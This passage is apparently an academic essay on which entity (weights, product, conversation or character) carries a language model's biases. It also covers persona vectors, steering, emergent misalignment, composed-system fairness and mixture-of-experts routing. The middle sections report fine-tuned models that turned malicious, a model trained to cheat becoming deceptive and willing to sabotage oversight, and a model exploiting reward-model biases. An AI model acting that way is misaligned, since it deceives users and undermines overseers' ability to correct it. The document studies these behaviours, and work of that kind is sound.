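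Most philosophers who discuss these candidates want to know which of them, if any, has a mind. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) call this the individuation problem in *Where is the Mind?*. Having a bias requires much less than having a mind, since even a shop scale can be biased. So a candidate that is too scattered or changeable to be a mind may still have a bias.

### The weights, the machines and the product

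Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, denies that we talk to a model or to the hardware it runs on. Beckmann and Butlin list his three reasons for ruling out the model: it is an abstract mathematical function, which need not be running anywhere; it doesn't change during a conversation; and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single description of its beliefs and desires fits.

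The first two reasons do not count against attributing a bias to a model. A recipe is abstract but can still reliably produce salty soup, and a constant bias may well belong to something that never changes. The third reason is stronger because it rules out attributing to the model any tendency that comes and goes with the context, though not those that persist across contexts.

Particular machines are less promising candidates for what has the disposition. One reply in a conversation may come from a data centre in New York and the next from one in Texas, while a single processor handles many conversations at once. A faulty machine could still have a bias of its own. To find it, an engineer would send identical text to several machines with randomness switched off and compare the answers. Machines that work properly also differ slightly in how they round numbers, but Beckmann and Butlin think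 these differences are probably too small to matter.

A company can replace every component of a product and keep its name. Even a single version may use several models: Congdon notes in a review of Chalmers's paper that some versions of GPT-5 send individual messages to different internal models. "ChatGPT is biased" can still describe the product, just as people can call a newspaper biased although its staff come and go, and check the claim by reading the paper. A customer may have access only to the product. But it would be a mistake to use last year's answers as evidence about this year's product without checking what has changed.

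### The conversation

Chalmers thinks we talk to a virtual entity tied to a thread of conversation memory. In the definition Congdon quotes, one running copy of a model succeeds another if it receives the conversation so far, including the latest question and answer. A thread is a series of such copies, each counted only while it is working on this conversation. The same thread can continue in a different data centre, or even on a different model.

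Suppose a user thanks a chatbot for harsh criticism in twenty messages, and its comments grow harsher. If its comments are mild again in a new conversation, the harshness belongs to the first conversation and will end with it. An experimenter can measure the harshness by saving the first conversation after the twentieth message and generating the next reply a hundred times.

In a comment on a Substack post by pauldfr, Simon Goldstein says that he and Harvey Lederman similarly treat each conversation with a model as its own agent, with its own beliefs and desires. He worries that much of the talk about role play comes from a misguided attempt to find one set of beliefs and desires for the whole model.

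This view fits poorly with some leans. If the employer ran each of the 100 CV trials in a new conversation, the trials involved 100 agents that made one choice each, and "it picked the first CV 65 times" describes the 100 agents as a group. Predicting what the next agent will do requires looking at the weights and instructions they all share. Goldstein could reply that he is only assigning beliefs and desires, and that other dispositions can belong to the model. That seems reasonable, but it means that one system's dispositions can belong to two different things.

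The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that no interlocutor persists through a conversation. Each step is processed separately, possibly in a different city, and only the transcript connects it to the step before. He compares this with seeing a different doctor at every appointment, each of whom has read the notes. Keeling and Street (2026) answer in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that two doctors differ in their memories and habits, whereas two copies of one model do not. If the second doctor were an exact duplicate of the first, it would be much more plausible that the patient was still seeing the same doctor.

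Beckmann and Butlin add that each step in a model's processing draws not only on the transcript but also on sets of numbers the model has stored for every earlier token. In Llama 3 70B, the step at token 101 draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. These links can carry something like a plan. When Claude had to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", its internal activity represented "rabbit" before it started writing the second line, which ended with that word. If another copy of the same model takes over, it normally rebuilds the stored numbers almost exactly from the transcript.

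A different model can't do this. If it took over after the words "His hunger", it would form its own plan and might end the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation contains two minds in succession, while Chalmers counts a single thread. It is easier to find out whether a *tendency* survives the change. The harshness the user encouraged might stop at the new model's first reply, or it might continue because the new model imitates the harsh comments still in the transcript.

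Congdon raises a different difficulty. When someone asks a helpful assistant to act as a villain, its apparent beliefs reverse at once, although the thread continues. He doubts the value of attributing beliefs that a single prompt can displace. But the assistant may change less than it appears to. Beckmann and Butlin cite research in which an assistant playing Voldemort still refused harmful requests, so something about the assistant had survived the change of role. A model that experimenters had pushed more deeply into the part did not refuse them.

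### The character

The difference between a program and its character is older than language models. Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot ELIZA played a psychotherapist called DOCTOR by repeating what people typed and asking stock questions. Mallory (2023) argues in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that talking to a chatbot is a kind of make-believe in which the program's output is a prop. The disposition to repeat people's words belonged to ELIZA, the program, and the character DOCTOR was an attentive listener only within the make-believe.

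Shanahan (2025) describes language models as able to adopt an endless variety of personas with suitable prompting. Shanahan has also considered agents that play a distribution of characters at once rather than a single fixed one. For example, the prompt "you are a reviewer" fits both a kind reviewer and a harsh one. The model could continue as either until its reply establishes which, so a second reply generated from the same point may come from the other.

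The best reason to think that such fleeting characters can have a lasting bias is that some of them recur. Chalmers uses the name "Aura" for a kind of character that people write to him about. It seems to emerge over a long conversation, and they often believe it is conscious. Beckmann and Butlin imagine a user who loses their account, starts again with the same model and coaxes it back into being Aura. It would be natural to say that the user had, to some extent, recovered the Aura they knew.

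Beckmann and Butlin therefore take seriously the view that a character in a given model is one mind across all its conversations. One objection is that the Auras in different conversations share no memories, and two users could tell them contradictory things. Beckmann and Butlin answer that separate branches of one mind could differ in their beliefs, as a person's beliefs differ at different times. This is a strange picture of a mind, but the Auras can share a disposition without sharing memories or being one mind, just as two glasses can both be fragile.

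In *The Persona Selection Model* (Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, 2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, including real people, fictional people and fictional robots, and that later training refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They distinguish the Assistant from the network that simulates it and from the whole product, and they attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant much more freely than to the network.

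Models fine-tuned to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests have gone on to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain this surprising effect by arguing that training on an answer makes the Assistant more like someone who would give that answer, and a person who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious in other ways. When the training requests openly asked for insecure code, the models did not show this wider change, even though the code was the same. This is good evidence that what a model learns from an example depends on what the example implies about the Assistant.

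Some mistakes, however, do not look like ones any character would make. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it concluded in its reasoning that this was correct. It then began its answer with "No", called the sum incorrect, reversed itself and apologised. Marks and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias toward answering "No" to simple arithmetic questions. Their best guess is that the model fails to combine two portrayals of the Assistant, one as someone knowledgeable and the other as someone who says "No" to such questions, perhaps because they look like tricks.

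They defend this kind of explanation with a story in which a character claims that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known better. Either way, the line is an attempt to portray the character, unless the number is there for some other purpose, such as a coded message. The defence is fair, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any odd behaviour could count as a poor portrayal. The theory would be easier to test if it predicted which errors should persist across characters. For example, if a model miscounts the letters in "strawberry" because the network lacks the information, it should also miscount them when playing a pirate.

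Keeling and Street also attribute beliefs and desires to characters, but they locate the characters in conversations rather than in the model. They begin with a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. Callum can predict the queen's next move from her desire for an orderly court. He can predict it just as well from Roberta's desire to keep the game going and her ideas about the queen, and this explanation still works when Roberta stops playing. The game therefore gives no reason to count the queen and the bard as minds in addition to the two players.

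Keeling and Street argue that no underlying agent plays a chatbot's character. Several models may contribute to one conversation, and what a model produces outside a dialogue often makes no sense as the behaviour of an agent. They also argue that the user isn't merely pretending, as the castaway in the film *Cast Away* does when he befriends a volleyball named Wilson. Two users can test their predictions about a chatbot against its next reply, whereas two castaways would have no reason to agree about what Wilson thinks. They conclude that the character is plausibly a real pattern in Dennett's sense, with a mind of its own, though they take no position on whether it is conscious.

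One objection is that the Assistant has much the same traits in every new conversation, which suggests that the traits were already in the weights. Keeling and Street reply that the weights hold only a potential character, which becomes actual in a conversation. That may be right for minds, but a model that would be blunt when playing a strict reviewer has that disposition before anyone asks it to review anything.

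### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose the employer's system runs on a model called X. It favours the first-listed CV under every character the employer gives it, but it is blunt only as a "strict reviewer". The employer tries the same characters with another model, Y, and gets these invented results:

| | Picks the first-listed CV | Makes blunt comments |
|---|---|---|
| X as strict reviewer | 66% | 80% |
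| X as friendly mentor | 64% | 5% |
| Y as strict reviewer | 51% | 75% |
| Y as friendly mentor | 50% | 6% |

With model X alone, bluntness changes with the character, but the lean toward the first CV does not. That lean could still come from the employer's other instructions rather than the weights, because those instructions also stayed the same. Changing only the model, from X to Y, removes the lean and barely affects the bluntness, so the lean belongs to the model and the bluntness to the character.

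Experimenters can test the other candidates the same way, by changing one, holding the rest fixed and checking whether the tendency changes. To test the conversation, they compare the next reply in an existing conversation with the first reply in a new one, using the same model and character. To test a product, they send the same text directly to the model, without the company's instructions and filters.

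Beckmann and Butlin report a small experiment of this kind on Qwen 3 32B, using a conversation that had led the model to behave like Aura. They left the words and the weights unchanged but shifted the stored numbers for the model's own earlier replies by about 15 per cent in the direction of an ordinary assistant. When asked ten times who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the change and a "language model" every time with it. The results are preliminary, but they suggest that the character depended on these stored numbers as well as on the words of the conversation.

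The bluntness can also be attributed to the model, since X is disposed to be blunt when its instructions call it a strict reviewer. Every trait of a character can be redescribed in this way as a conditional trait of the model. The character is still worth mentioning when it meets Bennett's unity condition. For example, if the instruction was only "you are a strict reviewer", and the system also marks harshly and queries gaps in employment, the character connects several tendencies that nobody requested. Keeling and Street concede that a character may add nothing when the whole instruction is "You are a pirate", since the instruction may explain the pirate talk as well as any appeal to the pirate's mind.

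The test can fail when model and character interact. Suppose X picks the first CV 80 per cent of the time as a strict reviewer, but X as a mentor and Y as either character pick it 50 per cent of the time. Starting from X as a strict reviewer, changing either the model or the character removes the lean. Each change, taken alone, seems to show that whatever was changed had the disposition. An accurate description has to name both the model and the character, as in "X leans toward the first CV when it is a strict reviewer".

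Preferences may often depend on both a mechanism inside the model and the character the model is presenting. Beckmann and Butlin describe research by Gilg and colleagues that found a signal inside a model that tracks how much it favours a task. When the model presented the ordinary assistant, the signal was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email. When it presented an "evil" character, the same signal was strong for phishing.

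The opposite failure can occur when there are two causes. If X's weights favour the first CV and the employer's instructions also include the words "begin with the first candidate", either may be enough to produce the bias by itself. If so, the bias would remain after deleting the instruction or replacing X with Y, and testing one change at a time would wrongly suggest that neither is a cause. The employer would also have to test both changes together.

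It can also be impossible to hold a character fixed while changing the model. Models X and Y may portray different sorts of strict reviewer when given the same prompt to act as one. If Y's reviewer is less blunt, the difference could come from Y's general manner or from how it portrays strict reviewers in particular. Trying several other characters would help distinguish these, because a gentler general manner should show in all of them.

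## Is there a common cause inside the model?

The employer's strict reviewer is blunt, marks harshly and queries gaps in employment. One state inside the model may produce all three tendencies, or each may have its own cause. If one state produces them, calling the model "strict" helps explain its behavior. The three tendencies should then grow and shrink together, and the model will probably be strict in ways that nobody has tested yet. If the causes are separate, "strict" is only a label for the three findings and gives no reason to expect a fourth.

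Doctors also have to ask whether a patient's symptoms share a cause. Anaemia can make a patient tired, pale and short of breath, and treating it may relieve all three symptoms. A patient with a rash, a sprained ankle and a cough is also "unwell", but calling them that doesn't explain any of the complaints.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known evidence for a common cause is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also becomes malicious in other behaviour. Marks and colleagues explain this by a change in the Assistant. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code for 6,000 Python tasks. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced it and found that fine-tuning on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance,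 also caused it. They gave the fine-tuned models 44 prompts on various subjects and counted the answers that showed malice or promoted something illegal or unethical.

One model was trained on wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on wrong advice produced a similar degree of misalignment in every field, while training on correct advice in the same fields did not produce it, so the subject matter was not the cause.

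Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini by rewarding it for wrong answers. A reward is a single number, which carries far less information than a written example, but the misalignment still spread. This suggests that training strengthened something already present in the model rather than teaching it each bad habit separately. The retrained model sometimes wrote in its reasoning about taking on another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

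Corrective training also worked across subjects. About 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment from a model trained on insecure code, and a similar amount of good health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent. A common cause would explain why health advice helped a model whose harmful training involved only code. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so the insecure coding seems to have had a partly separate cause.

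### How to find a direction for a trait

At each layer, a model represents a token as a long list of numbers called activations. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to find traits in these numbers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a persona vector as the difference between the average activations for replies that show a trait and the average for replies that do not.

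Suppose the list has only two numbers. They average (3, 1) over many flattering replies and (1, 2) over many candid ones. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives the vector for flattery, (2, −1).

We can detect flattery in a new reply by multiplying each of its activations by the matching number in the vector and adding the results. The candid average scores 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0 and the flattering average scores 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5. A reply with activations (2.5, 1) scores 4, so it looks like flattery.

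Researchers can change the trait by adding the vector to the activations while the model answers, which is called steering. This turns the candid average, (1, 2), into the flattering average, (3, 1). Subtracting the vector does the opposite.

The method assumes that different examples of the trait point in roughly the same direction. If one flattering reply differs from its candid counterpart by (4, 0) and another by (0, 4), the average difference is (2, 2), which describes neither. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) links such differences in direction to unreliable steering. They may also mean that one trait name covers several different things.

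Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few directions in a large collection. Each direction is called a feature, and their collection had 2.1 million. They searched it in four steps:

1. They measured each feature's average activity on the 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning.
2. They ranked the features by how much their activity had increased and kept 1,000.
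3. They added each feature to the original model to see whether misalignment appeared, and subtracted the most effective ones from misaligned models to see whether it faded. They limited the strength so that at most 10 per cent of answers became incoherent.
4. They read the texts that activated the remaining features most strongly to work out what each one represented.

The ranking can mislead, since a model trained on bad medical advice may have more active medical features just because its training was about medicine. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses a comparison in which shifts caused only by the subject matter cancel out, and prioritises features that rank highly in several fields. It also selects features by hand, favouring those whose descriptions mention things like toxic content or manipulation. Selecting by hand makes the search manageable,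 but also makes it easier for researchers to find the sort of character they expect.

Wang and colleagues ended their search with ten features. The strongest, which they named "toxic persona", responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in its activity also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

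The feature became more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, though the models still scored zero for misalignment. Misalignment appeared only when the proportion reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. The feature was therefore an early sign of a change in behaviour, which a list of past answers could not have provided.

### One cause or several?

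The toxic persona feature explains only some of the bad behaviour. Steering with it produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire could produce factual errors. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. No single feature's effects matched the mixture of bad behaviours in any fine-tuned model.

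Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of variety on a larger scale in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They tested 8 models and 13 fine-tuning datasets for eight kinds of misaligned behaviour. Models with similar overall rates could differ greatly in which kinds they showed, so a developer who knew only that a model was misaligned would not know whether to expect deception, harmful advice or something else.

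Different kinds of misalignment may also use some of the same parts of a model, in different proportions. For each fine-tuned model, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked the attention heads (the parts that carry information from one token to another) by how much they contributed to a direction associated with misalignment. Three of the top five heads were in the same locations in every model, and activity at those locations could partly replace the corresponding activity in another model.

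The effect of training also depends on what was in the model beforehand. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment spread unevenly across questions. The model's activations on a question before the narrow training helped predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards.

Sometimes the bad behaviour hardly spreads. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, the model became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but it scored zero on their main test of misalignment. The toxic persona feature still became more active, so greater activity does not always produce the malicious answers the feature was chosen to explain.

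*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that narrow training did produce misalignment, but concludes that the effect was more brittle than earlier research had implied and might partly reflect superficial properties of the data. The internal signals tracked in the study did not reliably change when behaviour changed. Those signals mostly described the training updates and were not persona features, so the result does not directly contradict Wang and colleagues. But it counts against assuming that every case of misalignment has the same internal signature.

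### Testing a trait in new situations

If a feature is a common cause, changing it should have related effects in situations that weren't used to find it. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, tested this in a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. For each of five personality traits, they wrote 500 pairs of opposite reactions to the same situation. Because the situation was the same within each pair, they were less likely to confuse a feature that represents parties, for example, with one that represents extraversion.

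The feature chosen for extraversion was active in 429 of the outgoing reactions and 110 of the reserved ones. When the reactions were reworded, the counts were 446 and 148, so the feature was not just responding to particular words. To be chosen, a feature had to visibly change the trait on at least one trial question when altered. This is a weak requirement, so the test on new situations matters more.

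In that test, users described a situation and asked for advice, and the model had to choose between options. The table gives the percentage of valid answers that chose an option typical of someone high in the trait:

| Trait | Feature subtracted | No change | Feature added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 62.8% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| Conscientiousness | 82.9% | 87.0% | 90.4% |
| Extraversion | 39.7% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
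| Neuroticism | 10.2% | 21.2% | 44.1% |
| Openness | 51.6% | 52.1% | 54.4% |

At least 94 per cent of the answers were valid in every condition, so the steering did not work by making the model unable to answer properly. It changed extraversion and neuroticism a lot but had little effect on openness.

Zhang, Wang and Su then used the same features in a test of social skills. Adding the extraversion feature improved the model's expressive skill and its ability to take another person's perspective, but made it worse at managing details. Adding the neuroticism feature weakened rule following and improved creative skill. These mixed effects are better evidence of a trait than a general rise or fall in performance would be, and they broadly match research on people. But they come from one small model tested only in English, and much of the evidence concerns the advice the model gives, not how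 it acts on tasks of its own.

### What steering can miss

Steering can also change a trait score by damaging the model. When Zhang, Wang and Su added a mean-difference vector for neuroticism, calculated much like a persona vector, the score rose to 92.9 per cent. But only 14.1 per cent of the answers were valid, and the score covered only those answers. For extraversion, the score fell whether they added or subtracted the vector. They did not match the strengths of steering with vectors and steering with features, so these results do not show that features always work better.

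*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that average coherence fell to 49.3 under steering, compared with about 88 with prompts. Steering changed personality and misalignment at least as well as prompts did, but was much worse at making a model imitate public figures, which requires specific knowledge. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) attributes such incoherence to activations moving far outside their normal range. When several tendencies change together under steering, the reason may therefore be that the model no longer works properly, rather than that the tendencies share a cause.

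Even when the answers stay coherent, a direction that changes a behaviour may not be what normally causes it. Alcohol, for example, makes many people talkative, but most talkative people are not drunk. A direction may also track a trait without influencing it much. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) reports Frising and Balcells' finding that directions for the same five personality traits were good at detecting the traits but weaker at changing them.

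Similar effects don't have to come from the same direction either. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) calculated separate vectors for autonomy, tool use, persistence, attitude to risk and deference. No two had a cosine similarity above 0.086, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet steering with them produced overlapping changes in how much agency the model showed. Comparing the vectors cannot show whether five separate causes have similar effects or all five vectors influence a single state later in the network.

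A more informative test is to remove a direction and check whether the model's existing tendency weakens. The toxic persona feature did fairly well on this test, because subtracting it made misaligned models behave better.

### A shared workspace

One cause could also produce many tendencies because many parts of the model can use it. In neuroscience, global workspace theory holds that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared space that many brain processes can read. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for something with a similar function in Claude models, without taking a position on whether the models have experiences.

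For each token in the model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated the activation direction that makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later in the text, on average over 1,000 prompts. Typically only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once. They account for at most a tenth of the variation in activations, but they are important because of how the rest of the model uses them.

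In one experiment, the model completed sentences about the capital, language and continent of France. Replacing the direction for "France" with the one for "China" changed all three answers to fit China. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, such replacements made the expected answer the most likely one 76 times, and doubling their strength raised this to 101. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly active before the replacement.

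The workspace does not control everything the model does. When a passage was in Spanish, replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace made the model say that the passage was in French and name Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But the model still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to. A bias might also work through such automatic processing, and a model could then act on it without being able to report it.

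One of their experiments bears more directly on traits. Another team had trained a model to exploit supposed biases in the programs that score its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes or recommending bottled water. At the start of this model's replies, "reward" and "bias" were among the most active words on all three kinds of prompt, including simple arithmetic. They never appeared in a version without that training. This suggests that one lasting representation underlies several odd habits, though the experiment measured only whether the words were present. A stronger test would be to remove them and see whether the model stopped adding chocolate to recipes.

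Gurnee and colleagues did run a removal test in another experiment. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections if someone interrupted a task to ask for them, then tested it without interruptions. Two tests scored its dishonesty from 0 to 1:

| Test | Original model | After training | Original, ethical words removed | After training, ethical words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting to a fabricated software bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
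| Resisting instructions to deceive a user | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

The same training made the model more honest on both the bug test and the deception test. Removing the directions for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" eliminated most of the improvement on the bug test (the gap between the original and the trained model shrank from 0.18 to 0.03) but only about a quarter of it on the deception test (0.33 to 0.25). "Honesty" may therefore refer to causes that only partly overlap. The experimenters also removed dozens of directions at a time, so even the bug result doesn't identify a single direction as the cause.

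While the research was under way, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, 2026) discussed it with one of its contributors, and their questions led to some changes in the report. This outside scrutiny was useful, but it was not an independent replication.

### Can evidence from inside stand alone?

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that internal findings cannot establish what kind of mental state a model has unless researchers also observe its behaviour in varied contexts. Their main example is belief. Researchers train a small network, called a probe, to tell from a model's activations whether a sentence is true. But a successful probe may have found a representation of what experts widely believe, which mostly coincides with what is true. One early probe trained on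 affirmative sentences failed on negated ones, so it had not found a general representation of truth.

Even a reliable probe might have detected acceptance rather than belief. The philosopher Michael Bratman uses "acceptance" for treating something as settled when deciding what to do, whether or not one believes it. An electrician may believe that a wire is probably dead but accept that it is live, because a mistake could kill her. Acceptance varies with what is at stake in a way that belief should not. To distinguish them in a model, an experimenter has to change the stakes and watch what the model does.

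Friedman and Duede compare this with research on electric fish, which sense their surroundings through an electric field. Researchers had studied the fish's responses by applying signals to the whole body. After watching the fish catch prey, scientists realised that these signals resembled communication from other fish, whereas prey produced signals over a small area of the body. When they tested small-area signals, they found a filtering mechanism that the earlier method would have missed.

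This criticism applies most strongly to probes. Experiments on trait features already use behaviour to choose and test the features, although 44 prompts or one set of requests for advice covers a narrow range of contexts. Friedman and Duede would also vary the model's tools, its instructions and the earlier conversation. They accept that internal research is worth doing, but they don't accept that it is the largest part of the answer.

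Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour cannot separate goals from biases without further assumptions, and a limited set of questions can miss a rare tendency. Internal evidence can help, since the toxic persona feature became more active before the test answers changed. But Wang and colleagues knew what the increase meant only because they had already connected the feature to malicious answers from other models.

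### When a trait name is only a label

Suppose a sycophantic chatbot praises weak poems, agrees with false opinions and abandons correct answers. An experimenter finds a direction for each tendency, removes the directions one at a time, and gets these invented results:

| | Praises weak poems | Agrees with false opinions | Abandons correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 60% | 50% | 40% |
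| Praise direction removed | 15% | 49% | 41% |
| Agreement direction removed | 61% | 12% | 39% |
| Abandonment direction removed | 59% | 51% | 9% |

Removing each direction affects only one of the three tendencies. If all three directions captured one common cause, removing any of them should have reduced all three tendencies without changing unrelated abilities such as arithmetic.

These results would not quite prove that "sycophantic" is just a label, because a single wish to please might still produce all three tendencies, and the experimenter might have removed only the last step leading to each. The evidence would be much stronger if the tendencies also varied independently across many models and contexts, and if training a model out of one left the others unchanged. It would be stronger still if several methods of searching inside the model found no state that altered all three without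 damaging its answers.

Vennemeyer and colleagues could change sycophantic agreement without changing praise, which resembles part of this pattern. "Misaligned" is a mixed case because bad training in one field spreads to others and some internal features recur, but the resulting behaviours differ too much for one cause to explain them all. A developer who has removed one of these behaviours still has to test for the others.

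## Can a system have a bias that none of its components has?

A search inside one model will not find the cause of a bias that comes from the way a product combines several models. Suppose a bank's loan system has a router and two models. Model X approves 80 per cent of the applicants it sees and model Y approves 40 per cent. Neither distinguishes between two groups of equally creditworthy people, but the router sends most of group 1 to X and most of group 2 to Y:

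| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to X (approves 80%) | 75% | 25% |
| Sent to Y (approves 40%) | 25% | 75% |
| Approved overall | 70% | 50% |

The 20-point gap is the difference in routing (0.5) multiplied by the difference between the models' approval rates (40 points). It would disappear if the router treated the groups alike, or if X and Y approved people at the same rate.

The router distinguishes between the groups, so it is biased in where it sends people, but only the system as a whole is biased in whom it approves. The router approves nobody, and being sent to Y is a disadvantage only because Y is stricter. If the bank retrained Y to approve 80 per cent as well, the gap would disappear without any change to the router.

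A gap can also appear when every component has the same rejection rate for both groups. Suppose applicants have to pass two filters, each of which rejects 20 in every 100 people from either group. In group 1, both filters reject the same 20 people, so 80 get through. In group 2, they reject different people, so only 60 get through. An auditor who tested the filters one at a time would find no difference between the groups.

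### Fair parts, unfair wholes

Computer scientists were studying this problem before the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, call a decision procedure fair if people who are similar for the purposes of a task have similar chances of each outcome. They then consider a website with room for one advertisement. A grocer bids to show its advertisement to Ann with probability 0.8 and to Bob with probability 0.2, because Ann buys more groceries. An employer bids for each of them with probability 0.5, because they are equally qualified. If the grocer wins whenever both bid, Ann sees the job advertisement 10 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.5) and Bob sees it 40 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.5). Each advertiser was fair by the standard of its own task. (The numbers are invented, but the case is theirs.)

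Dwork and Ilvento prove that changing the rule for ties cannot prevent this in general. For practically any two tasks, some pair of fair procedures will produce an unfair result when they compete. Their remedy is to choose an advertiser at random first, then ask whether it wants to bid. If each advertiser is equally likely to be chosen, Ann and Bob would each see the job advertisement 25 per cent of the time.

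A hiring process can also be unfair even when each of its stages is fair. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) shows this for a process in which a company decides whom to interview and then whom to hire. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) finds that the unfairness can be arbitrarily large even with two stages, because the later decision depends on who is left after the first. For example, a company may give two equally good people the same chance of a job but put one on a weak team and the other on a strong one. If it then promotes the best member of each team, the person on the weak team may be promoted while the other never is.

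### Biases that cancel

Unfair parts can also make a fair whole. Suppose model P approves 65 per cent of group 1 and 55 per cent of group 2, while model Q does the reverse, and the bank tosses a coin to decide which model handles each application. Both groups then have an approval rate of 60 per cent, but every applicant has met a model with a 10-point lean. (In an ensemble several answers would go into each decision, whereas here each applicant gets one model's verdict.)

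By Dwork and Ilvento's definition, this system is not biased, because an applicant's chance of approval before the coin toss is the same in either group. A member of group 2 whose application went to P may still feel wronged, since P would have been more likely to approve the same application from group 1. That is a fair complaint about P, but it doesn't show that the system favors group 1, because a member of group 1 whose application went to Q was equally unlucky.

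The balance also depends on how the bank divides applications between P and Q. If Q becomes too expensive and the bank sends 80 per cent of applications to P, group 1's approval rate rises to 63 per cent and group 2's falls to 57. The bank would then have created a 6-point gap without changing either model.

### What a statement about the system predicts

"The loan system favours group 1 by 20 points" is a useful description of the system with X and Y. It predicts next month's approvals as long as the routing and the models stay the same, and a regulator or an applicant may need nothing more. However, an engineer can't tell from it what to repair. The gap would disappear if both groups were routed equally or if X and Y had equal approval rates, but the number of approvals could differ. Splitting both groups evenly between X and Y would approve 60 per cent of all applicants, while making Y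 as lenient as X would approve 80 per cent.

The statement is also a poor guide to what happens when the system changes. If X breaks down and Y handles every application, both groups have an approval rate of 40 per cent and the gap disappears. Someone who pictured the system as a single loan officer prejudiced against group 2 would have expected the prejudice to remain.

Dwork and Ilvento conclude that tests of individual components cannot reliably show whether a system is fair. So a tester needs to know how the components fit together, and AI products combine them in several different ways.

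### Experts inside one model

Many large language models are mixture-of-experts models, which contain sub-networks called experts. For each token, a gate gives every expert in a layer a weight. The model runs only the experts with the highest weights and adds their outputs in proportion to those weights. If it runs two experts with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and they output 2 and 4, the layer passes on 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.6. OLMoE, a small open model, runs 8 of the 64 experts in each of its 16 layers, so a single token involves 128 expert runs, none of which makes a decision such as approving a loan or choosing a CV.

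*The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested three mixture-of-experts models on exam questions from nine fields and found that the experts specialised by subject much less than their name suggests. In the layers the paper describes in detail, a core of two to five experts together received between 30 and 70 per cent of the gate's weight, averaged over the fields. Suppressing the core in any one of the reported layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite cut the model's correct answers from 39 per cent to 12 per cent or less. But the paper did not systematically compare this with suppressing other experts, so the drop doesn't establish that the core matters more than they do.

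*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) argues that experts specialise in narrow operations, such as handling legal citations or joining fragments of words. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) finds that individual neurons specialise by subject, inside experts that handle a mix of subjects. Both findings can be true if specialisation in a subject like law doesn't occur at the level of whole experts.

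The gate may still treat social groups differently, as the bank's router does. Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *Limited Stereotype Control Through Routing Reweighting in MoE Language Models*, compared neutral prompts with prompts that contained a word for a group, such as "The female doctor said that". All five models they tested routed the two kinds of prompt differently. They then reduced the weight given to the experts that responded most to such words. In OLMoE this changed the chosen set of experts for 99.7 per cent of tokens in the affected layer, but the model's preference for stereotyped sentences fell only from 68.4 to 67.8 per cent. The largest change in this preference in any model was 1.3 points.

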